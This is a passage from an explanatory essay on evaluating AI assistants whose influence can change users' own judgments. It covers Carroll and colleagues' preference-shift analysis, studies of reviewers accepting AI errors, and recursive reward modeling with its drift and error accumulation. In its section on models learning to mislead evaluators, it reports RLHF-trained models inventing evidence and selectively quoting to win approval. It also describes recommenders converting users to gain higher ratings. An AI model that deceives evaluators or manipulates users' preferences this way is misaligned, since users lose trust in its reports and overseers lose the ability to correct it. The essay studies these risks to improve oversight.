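An action a can therefore change the world from s to s′, the person from θ to θ′, or both. A policy is optimal for a given θ if it maximizes expected total reward under R_θ. If no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", because her possible selves disagree about what the agent should do.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. He evaluates each action as follows:

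| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose a developer records Bob's rating at every step and adds the ratings up, as if they all came from one unchanging person. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory costs 100 points and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, the totals are:

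- **Always show conspiracy theories:** −100 + 100(H − 1)
- **Always do nothing:** 10H

Over two steps, doing nothing gets a total rating of 20 and the conspiracy theories get 0. Over three steps, the conspiracy theories lead 100 to 30, and over ten they lead 800 to 100. A system trained to maximize the total over three or more steps will convert Bob because he gives higher ratings once influenced, even though the developer never asked it to change him. In his natural state, Bob would have given the same ten steps a total of −1,000.

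Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a class of problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than is possible without it, then adding up moment-to-moment ratings favors the change over a long enough period, because the gain continues after the one-time loss from changing her.

Training systems to optimize only for short-term results doesn't reliably prevent distortion. It can remove influence that takes many steps or is rewarded slowly, but it can also leave out the harms that influence causes later. Clickbait gets attention at first but loses trust over time, so a recommender trained only to get the next click will choose it, while one trained on longer-term results may not.

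Another approach is to learn the person's reward function once and then optimize it, which is one way to interpret reward modeling. This system would leave Bob alone if it had learned from him in his natural state. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned from him, it would keep him that way and convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on new feedback may not fix it, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. The ongoing feedback in the 2018 design would likewise do little to protect a user whose assistant keeps reinforcing the same standard.

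A skeptic could object that the result depends on invented numbers, and that if an influenced Bob really gains 100 points at every step, he may be better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reasonably answer that adding up the ratings assumes 100 points means the same to the influenced and uninfluenced Bob, which is contested, and that real methods for learning rewards are unlikely to be accurate enough for the comparison. The example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

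θ can include beliefs, which is a more serious limitation for evaluation. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing, much as a developer might compare assisted readers with an unassisted control group. If beliefs count, an assistant that correctly reports a plot contradiction influences the reader, as does one that flatters her. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in reward, but they doubt that current methods can separate the two. For an evaluation assistant, this separation is the main difficulty.

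### Eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts

Once a person's evaluations can change, an objective has to specify which of them to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer. The table shows what the system would do under each if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Notion of alignment | Evaluations that count | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
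| Real-time reward | His own at each moment | Converts him if there are at least three steps | Favors making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His last one, applied to every step | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | His first one, applied to every step | Leaves him alone | Can lock in a bad starting point |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on how he would have developed |
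| Constrained real-time reward | His own at each moment, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | May forbid almost everything |
| Myopic reward | His current one, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Misses later harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that somebody judges correct | Depends on the state chosen | Somebody has to make that choice |
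| ParetoUD | Those of every state he could reach | Leaves him alone | Any state that objects can block a change |

ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction according to every reachable cognitive state:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ. ParetoUD selects a qualifying policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy would be better for one cognitive state without being worse for another.

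Most of the eight protect Bob, but some of those fail in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If an AI system encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward all still favor encouraging him. Initial reward is meant to remove the incentive to change people, but here the system changes Derek by giving him what he first wanted.

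Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the AI does not influence either man. The drawback of this caution is clearer with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she would dislike now but would want once she had more energy. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for her case as for Bob's, so under both objectives the trainer does nothing, although many people would think a nudge was fine.

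The two problems are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the numbers can justify nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. Somebody has to judge that Diana, when energetic, is a better guide to her own interests than Bob is to his when he is a conspiracy theorist. This seems to be the paper's strongest argument, and it doesn't depend on the list of eight being complete.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either tends to cause unwanted influence or is impractically cautious. They tested the objectives on a few tiny examples and acknowledge that they relied on their own judgment to label behavior good or bad, so the result doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

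They compare standard RLHF for language models most closely to final reward, because labelers judge an output after it may already have persuaded them. Assisted evaluation has the same structure. If the reader's only recorded verdict comes after reading the notes, training gives no weight to the verdict she would have given before.

Constrained real-time reward would be useless for an evaluation assistant if beliefs count as part of θ, because it would prohibit telling the reader anything that changed her mind. ParetoUD, which allows only unambiguously desirable influence, is more promising. It would allow a note about a plot contradiction, which the reader would probably welcome both before and after reading it. Notes that make her care more about pace might please her only after they have changed her, in which case ParetoUD would block them. But it would also block a patient introduction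 to slow novels if she would refuse one today, even if she would later be very glad of one.

### Counting mistakes when the answer is known

The developer doesn't have to choose between selves when a fact settles the matter, because they can count how often people accept something false. For example, *Bias in the Loop*, the study in which annotators tended to leave some AI errors uncorrected, showed 2,784 participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly from an AI system, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they could control the errors.

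Undercorrection is accepting a wrong suggestion, and overcorrection is rejecting a right one. People corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They corrected 31% of errors that they could recognize only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

In a table from BlackBerry's report, the suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of people accepted it, because seeing that it was correct required knowing about two ways of accounting for emissions. People accepted a wrong suggestion 69% of the time when spotting the error required knowing the rules. This comparison rests on very few tables, but it shows how badly reviewers can do when they lack the knowledge to check a suggestion.

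Overall accuracy can hide this. The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones. Someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would be right 57% of the time. Participants averaged 66% when they only had to flag an error and 68% when they also had to supply the correct figure.

That extra work made people accept more wrong suggestions but reject fewer right ones. A developer would have concluded that it made the reviewers worse if they counted only missed errors, or slightly better if they looked only at accuracy. The accuracy difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took.

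People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. But more than half of the suggestions they scored were wrong, which favors anyone inclined to reject them, so the result isn't a reason for developers to hire only skeptics. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same skepticism could easily do more harm than good. The study also had no group working without suggestions, so we can't tell from it how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

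### Models that learned to mislead evaluators

The suggestions in that experiment didn't adapt to the people reading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. The model either answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote a program to solve a problem. Both kinds of task had known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more if they were right.

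After RLHF, people approved the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose in all three settings:

| What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a reward model trained for this task scored highly | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers that a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, scored highly | 46.7% | 70.2% |
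| Programs that passed the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the question-answering task, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective quotations and invented evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

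Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the reported effect came from an unrealistic setup. They found that the reward models in the question-answering task never saw the passage, so they couldn't check answers against it. The model in training saw only a shortened passage, which in roughly 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, it could earn a higher score only by making its answers sound correct.

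A rerun of the version with the general reward model gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking, in which the reward model gives higher scores while the answers get worse. In another run that withheld the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return. The missing passages therefore explain why the original model learned so little, but don't fully explain why it learned to mislead.

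Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, though they also found shortened prompts in the programming task. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect, but it doesn't refute the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from this particular model.

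The flawed setup is also uncomfortably close to the situation recursive reward modeling is meant for. The first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. The comparison isn't very good, because those judges had other help. But a reader who scores an assistant's notes without reading the novel is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. If training rewards the notes she finds convincing, she needs some way to check them against the book.

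### Comparing valid and invalid critiques

A developer can measure how well people resist bad notes by giving them some valid critiques and some invalid ones. For example, half could describe a real contradiction in a novel, and half could describe one that isn't there. Everyone decides whether to accept each critique, without knowing how many are false. The score is:

discrimination = share of valid critiques accepted − share of invalid critiques accepted

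Suppose one group of people accepts 80% of valid critiques and 60% of invalid ones, a difference of 20 points, and a second group accepts 80% and 20%, a difference of 60 points. A developer who tested only valid critiques couldn't tell the groups apart, because both accept 80% of them. With 200 critiques of each kind and independent judgments, the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points in the first group and 8 in the second.

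How well people discriminate between valid and invalid critiques doesn't depend on what share of the critiques are valid, but the quality of the critiques they accept does. Suppose 90 of every 100 critiques are valid, and people accept 80% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones. They will accept 72 valid critiques and 6 invalid ones, so about 92% of the critiques they accept are valid. But if training makes invalid critiques more common, until they are half of the total, only about 57% of the accepted critiques will be valid, even though people still accept each kind at the same rate.

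The developer should also find out what people believe without a critique, by asking another group a neutral question about each alleged flaw. Suppose the results are:

| | Believe the flaw is there without a critique | Believe it with a critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Invented flaws | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

Critiques narrowed the gap between people's acceptance rates for real and invented flaws from 25 points to 20. People found far more real flaws with the critiques, but their acceptance of invented ones rose even more. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the assistant invents flaws and how much damage each mistake does. A good assistant should widen the gap. If people had accepted only 20% of the invented flaws, the critiques would have widened it to 60 points.

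The invalid critiques have to be convincing. If a developer writes clumsy ones and the assistant writes polished ones, people will do much better in the test than in practice. It is better to collect mistakes the assistant made and have experts confirm that they are mistakes. Valid and invalid critiques should also have similar length and tone, or people may learn only to distrust short ones. The developer needs to repeat the test after each round of training, since the assistant may have learned which mistakes people miss.

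The biggest gap in this test is that it doesn't catch misleading selection. An assistant that lists only weaknesses, all of them true, would get a perfect record for validity. To catch this, the developer can use pairs where one option is known to be better, such as two programs of which only one works, and have the assistant argue for each option using only true statements. If people choose the working program 80% of the time when the notes favor it, but choose the broken one 60% of the time when the notes favor that one, discrimination is again only 20 points. In that case, the selection misled people even though every statement was true.

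### Tests for cases without a known answer

A developer who can't establish which novel is better can still check whether the assistant's influence depends on readers not knowing how it selected its notes. One group sees notes about pace, and another sees the same notes but is clearly told that the assistant looked only for slow passages. Suppose the notes raise the share of people choosing the faster novel by 30 points without the explanation and 12 points with it. About 18 points then depended on people not knowing the selection rule, and Susser and colleagues would worry about that part most.

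Even after a bias is disclosed, people may not correct for it, because they can't guess what the notes left out, or they may correct too much and ignore a good point. The disclosure can also influence them itself, as the labels naming human and AI authors did in the experiment on style. If a reader's verdict doesn't change after the disclosure, she may have considered the selection rule and found it harmless, or she may have skipped the explanation.

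Reversing the emphasis can catch omissions that disclosure doesn't fix. After the reader gives her verdict, the developer shows her equally accurate notes with the opposite emphasis and asks again. If she learns about the eleven details and switches to the slower novel, the original notes probably misled her about something she cares about. If she keeps her choice, the developer can be a little more confident in it, although the reader may just want to be consistent. Some readers will switch every time they see new notes, which shows the developer that their verdicts are easy to change but not which notes misled them. Giving both sides equal space isn't automatically neutral, because one novel may have more wrong with it.

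The developer can check whether the reader later endorses the influence itself. Some weeks after she has read both novels, the developer shows her the original notes and what they omitted, and asks whether she is glad they affected her choice. She might say that the notes saved her from a dull book, or that they put her off one she would have loved. Her answer is useful evidence, but endorsement can also result from the influence itself, as when Bob endorses his conversion after being converted.

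A better version also asks her beforehand what kinds of influence she would accept. She might want the assistant to report contradictions and unfinished plots, but not to tell her how much pace should matter. An influence that she approves of both beforehand and afterwards comes close to unambiguous desirability, although the test covers only two of the states she could reach. Like ParetoUD, the test is also cautious, because it rules out changes that people would refuse in advance but sometimes come to value.

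The tests are weakest on matters such as whether a narrator is dry or cold. Experts can't label one description valid and the other invalid, so the discrimination score doesn't apply. If a user said beforehand that she enjoys having a critic change her taste, it seems fine for the assistant to argue for the narrator. If she asked only for help finding mistakes, the assistant probably shouldn't make that argument, even if the argument would have persuaded her.

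## Checking for drift as levels of assistance are added

An assistant could make a reader care very slightly more about pace and still pass every test of its influence, because the effect would be too small to notice in one batch of verdicts. But in recursive reward modeling, those verdicts train the next agent, which then helps her judge the one after it. The effect can reappear in the next agent's notes and grow.

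As levels of assistance are added, the standard for judging outputs can change (target drift), and agents can also get progressively worse at meeting a fixed standard (error accumulation). A developer needs to check for both, because a test that detects one can easily miss the other.

### A dead knight and a growing taste for pace

Suppose a level-1 assistant summarizes the chapters of a fantasy novel but leaves out a knight's death in chapter 12. The level-2 assistant assesses the characters from those summaries and reports that the author forgot the knight, since he never appears again. The reader hates abandoned characters, so she marks the novel down. From verdicts like this one, the writing agent learns to bring every character back in the last chapter, even those who died. This is error accumulation rather than a change in what the reader wanted, and she could have found the mistake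 by reading chapter 12.

Target drift can happen even when every note is accurate and every agent does what the reader's latest verdicts reward. Suppose the level-1 notes always mention pace first, so she gives it slightly more weight than she would have alone. The next assistant learns from her verdicts that pace matters, so it opens its notes with a count of slow chapters. She then picks fast novels a bit more often, and the assistant after that reports on little else. By level 4 she may be choosing books she wouldn't have wanted at the start.

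The developer could look for errors by comparing the notes with the book. This would reveal the missing death but find nothing wrong with the notes about slow chapters. To check for target drift, the developer could ask the reader at each level to choose between short, reliable descriptions of books that differ in pace and depth. Her answers would show her growing taste for pace. They would not change in the case of the knight, because she was misinformed about the book but still wanted the same things. Counting changed verdicts would detect both problems but wouldn't show which one had occurred.

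### What the induction needs

Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes will lead to larger mistakes in training the next, or whether developers can make the process self-correcting, for example by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes. They suggest that if error accumulation has a limit and reward modeling produces aligned agents, one can argue that the whole hierarchy is aligned, using reasoning similar to mathematical induction.

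The base case of such a proof is that A1 is aligned, since the user trained it on judgments she made alone. The inductive step is that whenever A(k−1) is aligned, a user with its help can train an aligned Ak. Together, these imply that aligned agents can be trained for as many levels as the developer wants.

The base case of the induction is already doubtful if labelers had to guess what the user wanted. The inductive step also has to hold at high levels, where she can check very little for herself. Finally, "aligned" must mean the same thing at every level, which is the easiest condition to overlook. If it means "in accordance with what the user wants at this level", every step of the induction can succeed while the agents move away from what she wanted at level 1.

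Let I(k) be the standard the user applies at level k. Suppose that we can measure how far an agent is from a standard, and how far two standards are from each other, on a single scale. If every agent is within ε of the standard at its own level, and the standard moves by at most δ between levels, then:

distance from Ak to I(1) ≤ ε + (k − 1)δ

If δ is zero, the limit is ε at every level and the induction works. Otherwise, bounded errors are not enough. For example, if ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, the tenth agent could be 0.47 from the original standard, even though no agent was more than 0.02 from the standard it was trained on.

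Even with a fixed target, a system can get worse through a series of updates that each pass a check. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study systems that accept an update only if it passes an automatic check. They construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a limited test while the true score falls. Because the true objective never changes, this is a mathematical analogue of error accumulation. The construction proves that such chains can exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

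Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams, and the user gives instructions at every rank. If everyone is very competent, they write, the company can solve problems that no one person could even evaluate. That seems right, but competent teams can still come to pursue whatever is easiest to report to the next manager. The user could prevent this by being involved at every rank, if she gives each rank the same instructions.

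### Coarse feedback and missing aspects

The 2018 proposal also warns that the user's feedback may grow coarser and that agents may optimize neglected aspects arbitrarily. Both problems make a constant standard harder to maintain. At level 1 the user might compare two paragraphs, but at later levels she might compare two novels using a page of notes on each.

In the earlier pair, she prefers novel a as long as her weight on pace is below about 0.43. If she picks novel a, the developer learns only that her weight is below that. An assistant that assumes 0.1 and one that assumes 0.4 would both fit her verdict, but they would write very different notes. Coarse feedback therefore leaves plenty of room for drift that can't be detected from her verdicts, though it doesn't cause the drift.

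The induction carries up to the next level only the properties that somebody evaluates, so it doesn't protect a neglected aspect such as a novel's humor. Testing the notes for errors won't reveal the problem, because there is no note about humor. A test for target drift could also miss it, since the user's own standard may be unchanged. To detect it, someone has to read some of the novels.

### Book summaries built from summaries

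The best-known practical test is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), in which OpenAI researchers, including Leike, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it, so having them judge summaries of full books would have been extremely expensive.

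The researchers instead split each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. The model summarized each passage, merged groups of 10 to 13 summaries into new ones, and then merged those, usually reaching a summary of the whole book after three rounds. At each stage, labelers wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons. Wu and colleagues consider this a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are seen as help for the person judging the higher ones. However, they used one model for all the stages instead of a series of increasingly capable agents.

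Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. They compared summaries of passages with the book's own text, and higher-level summaries with the earlier summaries they were based on. They weren't supposed to consider whether those earlier summaries were faithful to the book.

A passage in *Pride and Prejudice* illustrates the risk. A man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance. The model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Under the labeling rule, a summary at the next stage would be accurate if it repeated the proposal and inaccurate if it restored the dance, because its input contained nothing about dancing.

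Dividing the book also lost information, even where no single summary was wrong. Wu and colleagues mention love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end. These are unintentional examples of the neglected aspects that the 2018 proposal warned about.

For the final evaluation, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the model could not have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its summaries were significantly worse than human ones on average and often read like lists of events.

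The full-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual stage. Wu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the final summary contains the errors from every stage below it. That probably explains much of the drop, but the two sets of scores also use different standards. People who rated the individual stages compared each summary with its direct input, while people who rated the full-book summaries had read the book. A final summary that repeated a false marriage proposal from its input could get a high score from the first group and a low one from the second. Some of the drop may therefore come from judging the summaries against the book, which is the right standard, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

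Training on the whole tree of tasks brought no gain on full books. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their first merge did about as well, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

The researchers suggest several reasons. They did little tuning of the largest models because of the cost, and only about a third of the training tasks were passages, although passages make up most of the work in a real book. The higher tasks also had worse inputs, and labelers agreed less when the input summaries were less coherent. This last explanation is the most worrying for recursive evaluation, because it means that poor work at lower levels can make human feedback at higher levels less reliable. But none of these reasons explains the final model's decline well, and the researchers couldn't rule out a bug or chance.

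### Whether the labeling rule changed the target

The users presumably wanted good summaries of books. Labelers above the first stage rewarded good summaries of summaries, so in one sense the rule changed the target. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they write that the labeler would ideally judge how well a summary covers the relevant part of the book, using the lower-level summaries as help and checking the original when needed. They chose the simpler rule because their models could take in only a limited amount of text, and because the alternative would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

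One could object that nothing drifted. Labelers followed the same rule at every merge, and they didn't come to prefer marriage proposals to dances. The developers knowingly substituted an easier target at the start, and readers of the full books later showed the drawbacks. On this view, the experiment is about how errors accumulate under a convenient labeling rule.

This is probably better described as a change of target that the developers built into the process. The wording of the rule stayed the same, but the text it referred to was further removed from the book after each merge. A labeler could apply the rule perfectly and still approve a summary that the reader would reject. This differs from the reader's growing taste for pace, since no labeler's preferences had to change. Giving labelers access to the book is also a fairly simple remedy.

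One other instruction comes closer to target drift. Labelers judged all summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence. They also judged abstraction, mainly at the higher stages, favoring summaries that described larger themes instead of listing events, and they decided for themselves how much it should count. This makes sense, because a reader wants more about themes from a summary of a whole book than from a summary of two pages. But it means the standard was supposed to vary by stage, so a labeler who gradually gave abstraction more weight would have been following the instructions.

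### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judging becomes easier when each level evaluates the criticism below it. This team, which is not the one that studied models misleading evaluators, recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees to answer multiple-choice questions. Each of the five tests had 64 questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes per question.

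At the first level, a person saw two earlier answers with their reasoning, criticized them, and gave an answer. At the second level, a person also saw two critiques, and at the third, two critiques of critiques. The first experiments used only human work. In later experiments, people judged answers and critiques written by a smaller and a larger version of Qwen2.5, a language model, on questions that the models answered better than the people did.

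| Test | Whose work people judged | Accuracy alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Other people's | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics | Other people's | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Chinese reading | Other people's | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | not tested |
| Figure reasoning | Other people's | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | not tested |
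| Civil service exam | Other people's | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | not tested |
| Harder mathematics | Smaller model's | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Harder mathematics | Larger model's | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English | Smaller model's | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Harder English | Larger model's | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The human-only results are encouraging because accuracy rose at every level. Higher levels use more labor in total, so Wen and colleagues compared them with majority votes that took about the same effort. In mathematics, third-level critiques were right 93.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a vote among second-level critiques. In English, the figures were 67.2% and 63.0%. With 64 questions, each worth about 1.6 percentage points, these leads amount to two or three questions.

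With AI work, third-level accuracy was lower than second-level accuracy in three of the four cases. The declines were only one to three questions, so they don't show that a third level does harm, but they also don't support the claim that judging keeps getting easier with each level. The big improvement came from seeing any AI work at all, as one would expect when the AI is better at the test.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether another level had helped. On the harder English test with the smaller model, confidence rose very slightly from the second level to the third while accuracy fell by three points. The researchers also removed questions that the models always got right or always got wrong. This makes it easier to see whether critiques help, but it excludes questions on which every answer a person sees would be wrong, which are where an overseer's input is most needed.

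AI systems did much worse as critics. In most cases, their critiques at any level were little or no more accurate than their first answers. Some models improved on hard questions. Gemma 2's accuracy in mathematics, for example, rose from 22.8% to 27.3% over three levels of critique. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the first answers were often wrong, so part of the gain could be regression to the mean.

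The most useful result for error accumulation comes from cases where both inputs were wrong. In these cases, Gemma reached the right answer 13.6% of the time at the first level of critique, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. The version of Qwen in this test did so between 1% and 2% of the time at every level. When both inputs were right, the third-level critics kept the right answer more than 92% of the time. These critics therefore tended to preserve agreement whether or not it was correct, so a mistake that two assistants share is likely to survive.

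Wen and colleagues note that most real tasks, such as product design, are subjective or hard to score, but all of their tests have an answer key. Critics could get better or worse at finding the right option, but nothing they read could change which option was right. The experiments can therefore measure error accumulation but not target drift. People could also see the original question at every level, which helps keep the target fixed, whereas the labelers in the book experiment didn't have the original book.

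### Other multi-level systems

Recent work on summaries suggests how much access to the original matters. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) used versions of Llama 3.1 to test the method of merging summaries on 151 sets of court documents and 194 recent books. They warn that repeated merging can amplify invented details. On nearly every measure, the best result came from a variant of the method that brought source passages back into the merging. Replacing the intermediate summaries with source passages improved one measure of faithfulness on books by about 10 points for the smaller model. Keeping both did best overall, probably because the summaries covered more of the story.

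These were automatic measures, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed. Still, the finding fits Wu and colleagues' suspicion that labelers should have been able to consult the book. It also fits simpler experiments in which language models repeatedly translate or rephrase one another's output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports more distortion in longer chains of this kind.

A second layer of criticism may add little if it only checks for mistakes the first layer missed. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an office system with AI critics for code, for charts and for the final output. Of 522 sessions, 392 needed correction. The code and chart critics caught the problem in 344 of these, or 88%. The output critic caught 7 of the remaining 48, and users rejected the other 41. At the same 88% rate, the output critic would have caught about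 42. The critics had different jobs, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it does show why a developer shouldn't multiply catch rates together as though each layer checked a fresh sample of mistakes.

Other systems train the judge along with the agent. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method in which a "meta-judge" compares judgments and helps train the judge. It also notes that many such methods still begin with human-written prompts, supervised training or judging formats that people designed. People therefore shape the initial standard, but this doesn't ensure that the judge keeps to it as training continues.

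*J-Zero* (2026) reports a useful check on a judge of this kind. The system trains the judge on pairs of better and worse responses that it generates itself, and at each round the researchers showed the pairs to an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. For one type of pair, the outside model agreed with the system's choice only 21.1% of the time in the first round, and less than half the time in the first three rounds. The researchers needed an evaluator outside the loop to see this, but theirs was another AI system, so its agreement in later rounds wouldn't show that the judge had come closer to what any user wanted.

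There is much less evidence from tasks without a fixed answer. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* reports a small trial in which four people rated a paper 5 or 6 after reading one AI critique. The AI reviewed the same critique, but it gave a rating of 8 and found no failings. It also inferred a rating of 6 from a human critique whose author had given the paper a 3. An AI reader can evidently take a different verdict from the same criticism, and such differences could build up over several levels. The trial covered only one paper and didn't continue for further levels.

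| Work | What the results were compared with | Whether it could show target drift |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Direct inputs during training, and ratings by people who had read the books | Only partly, because nobody tracked how labelers weighed the criteria |
| Wen and colleagues | Answer keys | No |
| Ou and Lapata | Source texts and expert summaries | No |
| *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* | Whether users accepted the output | No, because it didn't measure changes in users' standards |
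| *J-Zero* | An outside AI model's preferences | Only relative to that model |
| *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* | Human ratings of one paper | In principle, but it would need more papers and levels |

### The arithmetic of drift

There are no good measurements of target drift over several levels, but a simple model can at least show what to expect. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

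Start with error accumulation. The reader has a correct verdict on each pair of novels, and each level reproduces the verdict from the level below 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time it reverses it, independently of earlier mistakes. A verdict at level k matches the original if the level below matched and this level didn't reverse it, or if the level below was wrong and this level happened to reverse it back. With m(k) as the share that match:

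m(k) = 0.95 × m(k − 1) + 0.05 × (1 − m(k − 1))

Starting from m(0) = 1, this gives:

m(k) = (1 + 0.9^k) / 2

Agreement with the original verdicts is about 86% after three levels and 67% after ten, and eventually approaches 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. A developer who compares only neighboring levels would see 95% agreement every time. Small improvements matter a lot, because with 99% agreement per level, about 91% of verdicts would still match after ten levels.

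The 67% figure assumes that the assistants' errors are independent. If all the assistants misjudge the same 5% of pairs and pass those verdicts on, agreement with the original stays at 95%, but comparing the levels with one another would never reveal the mistakes, because all the assistants would agree.

For target drift, suppose the reader's weight on pace starts at 0.30 and each level of notes raises it by 0.05. Without any check, it reaches 0.45 after three levels, past the 0.43 at which she switches from novel a to novel b, even though each step was small. After ten levels it is 0.80, and she judges novels mostly on pace.

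Now suppose that something halves the inherited shift at each level before the new notes add their 0.05. If s(k) is the total shift:

s(k) = 0.5 × s(k − 1) + 0.05

The shift is 0.05 after one level, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three. It approaches 0.10, where halving removes exactly as much as the new notes add. Her weight on pace therefore never goes above 0.40, and she keeps choosing novel a.

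| Levels | Verdicts that match the original, with independent errors | Weight on pace, unchecked | Weight on pace, with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If the process retains a fraction c of the inherited shift, the total settles at 0.05 / (1 − c). A correction that removes only a fifth of the inherited shift at each level has c = 0.8, so the total approaches 0.25. The reader would switch to novel b at the fourth level instead of the third. Even the halving process doesn't bring her back to 0.30, and under it a reader who started at 0.35 would still cross the line.

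Processes that pull towards a settling point do occur in chains of language models. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text 50 times in a row, starting from 20 human-written texts. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. To estimate the pull, they fitted a line:

final value = intercept + slope × initial value

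A slope near zero means that the chain ends at about the same value wherever it starts. The pull toward a common value was stronger for open-ended instructions than for constrained ones, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Properties after many steps often differed significantly from those after one step, so testing only one wasn't enough.

This is a reason for caution about the halving model, because a process can be stable and still settle in the wrong place. Its stability depends on how much of its past stops affecting it, and that may include the user's original standard. Halving helps the reader only because it pulls her weight back towards 0.30, which requires a record of what she wanted before the notes, such as judgments she made without assistance. Perez and colleagues measured features of texts, not anyone's preferences, so we can't infer from their results how fast a reader's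 standard would move.

### Telling errors from drift in practice

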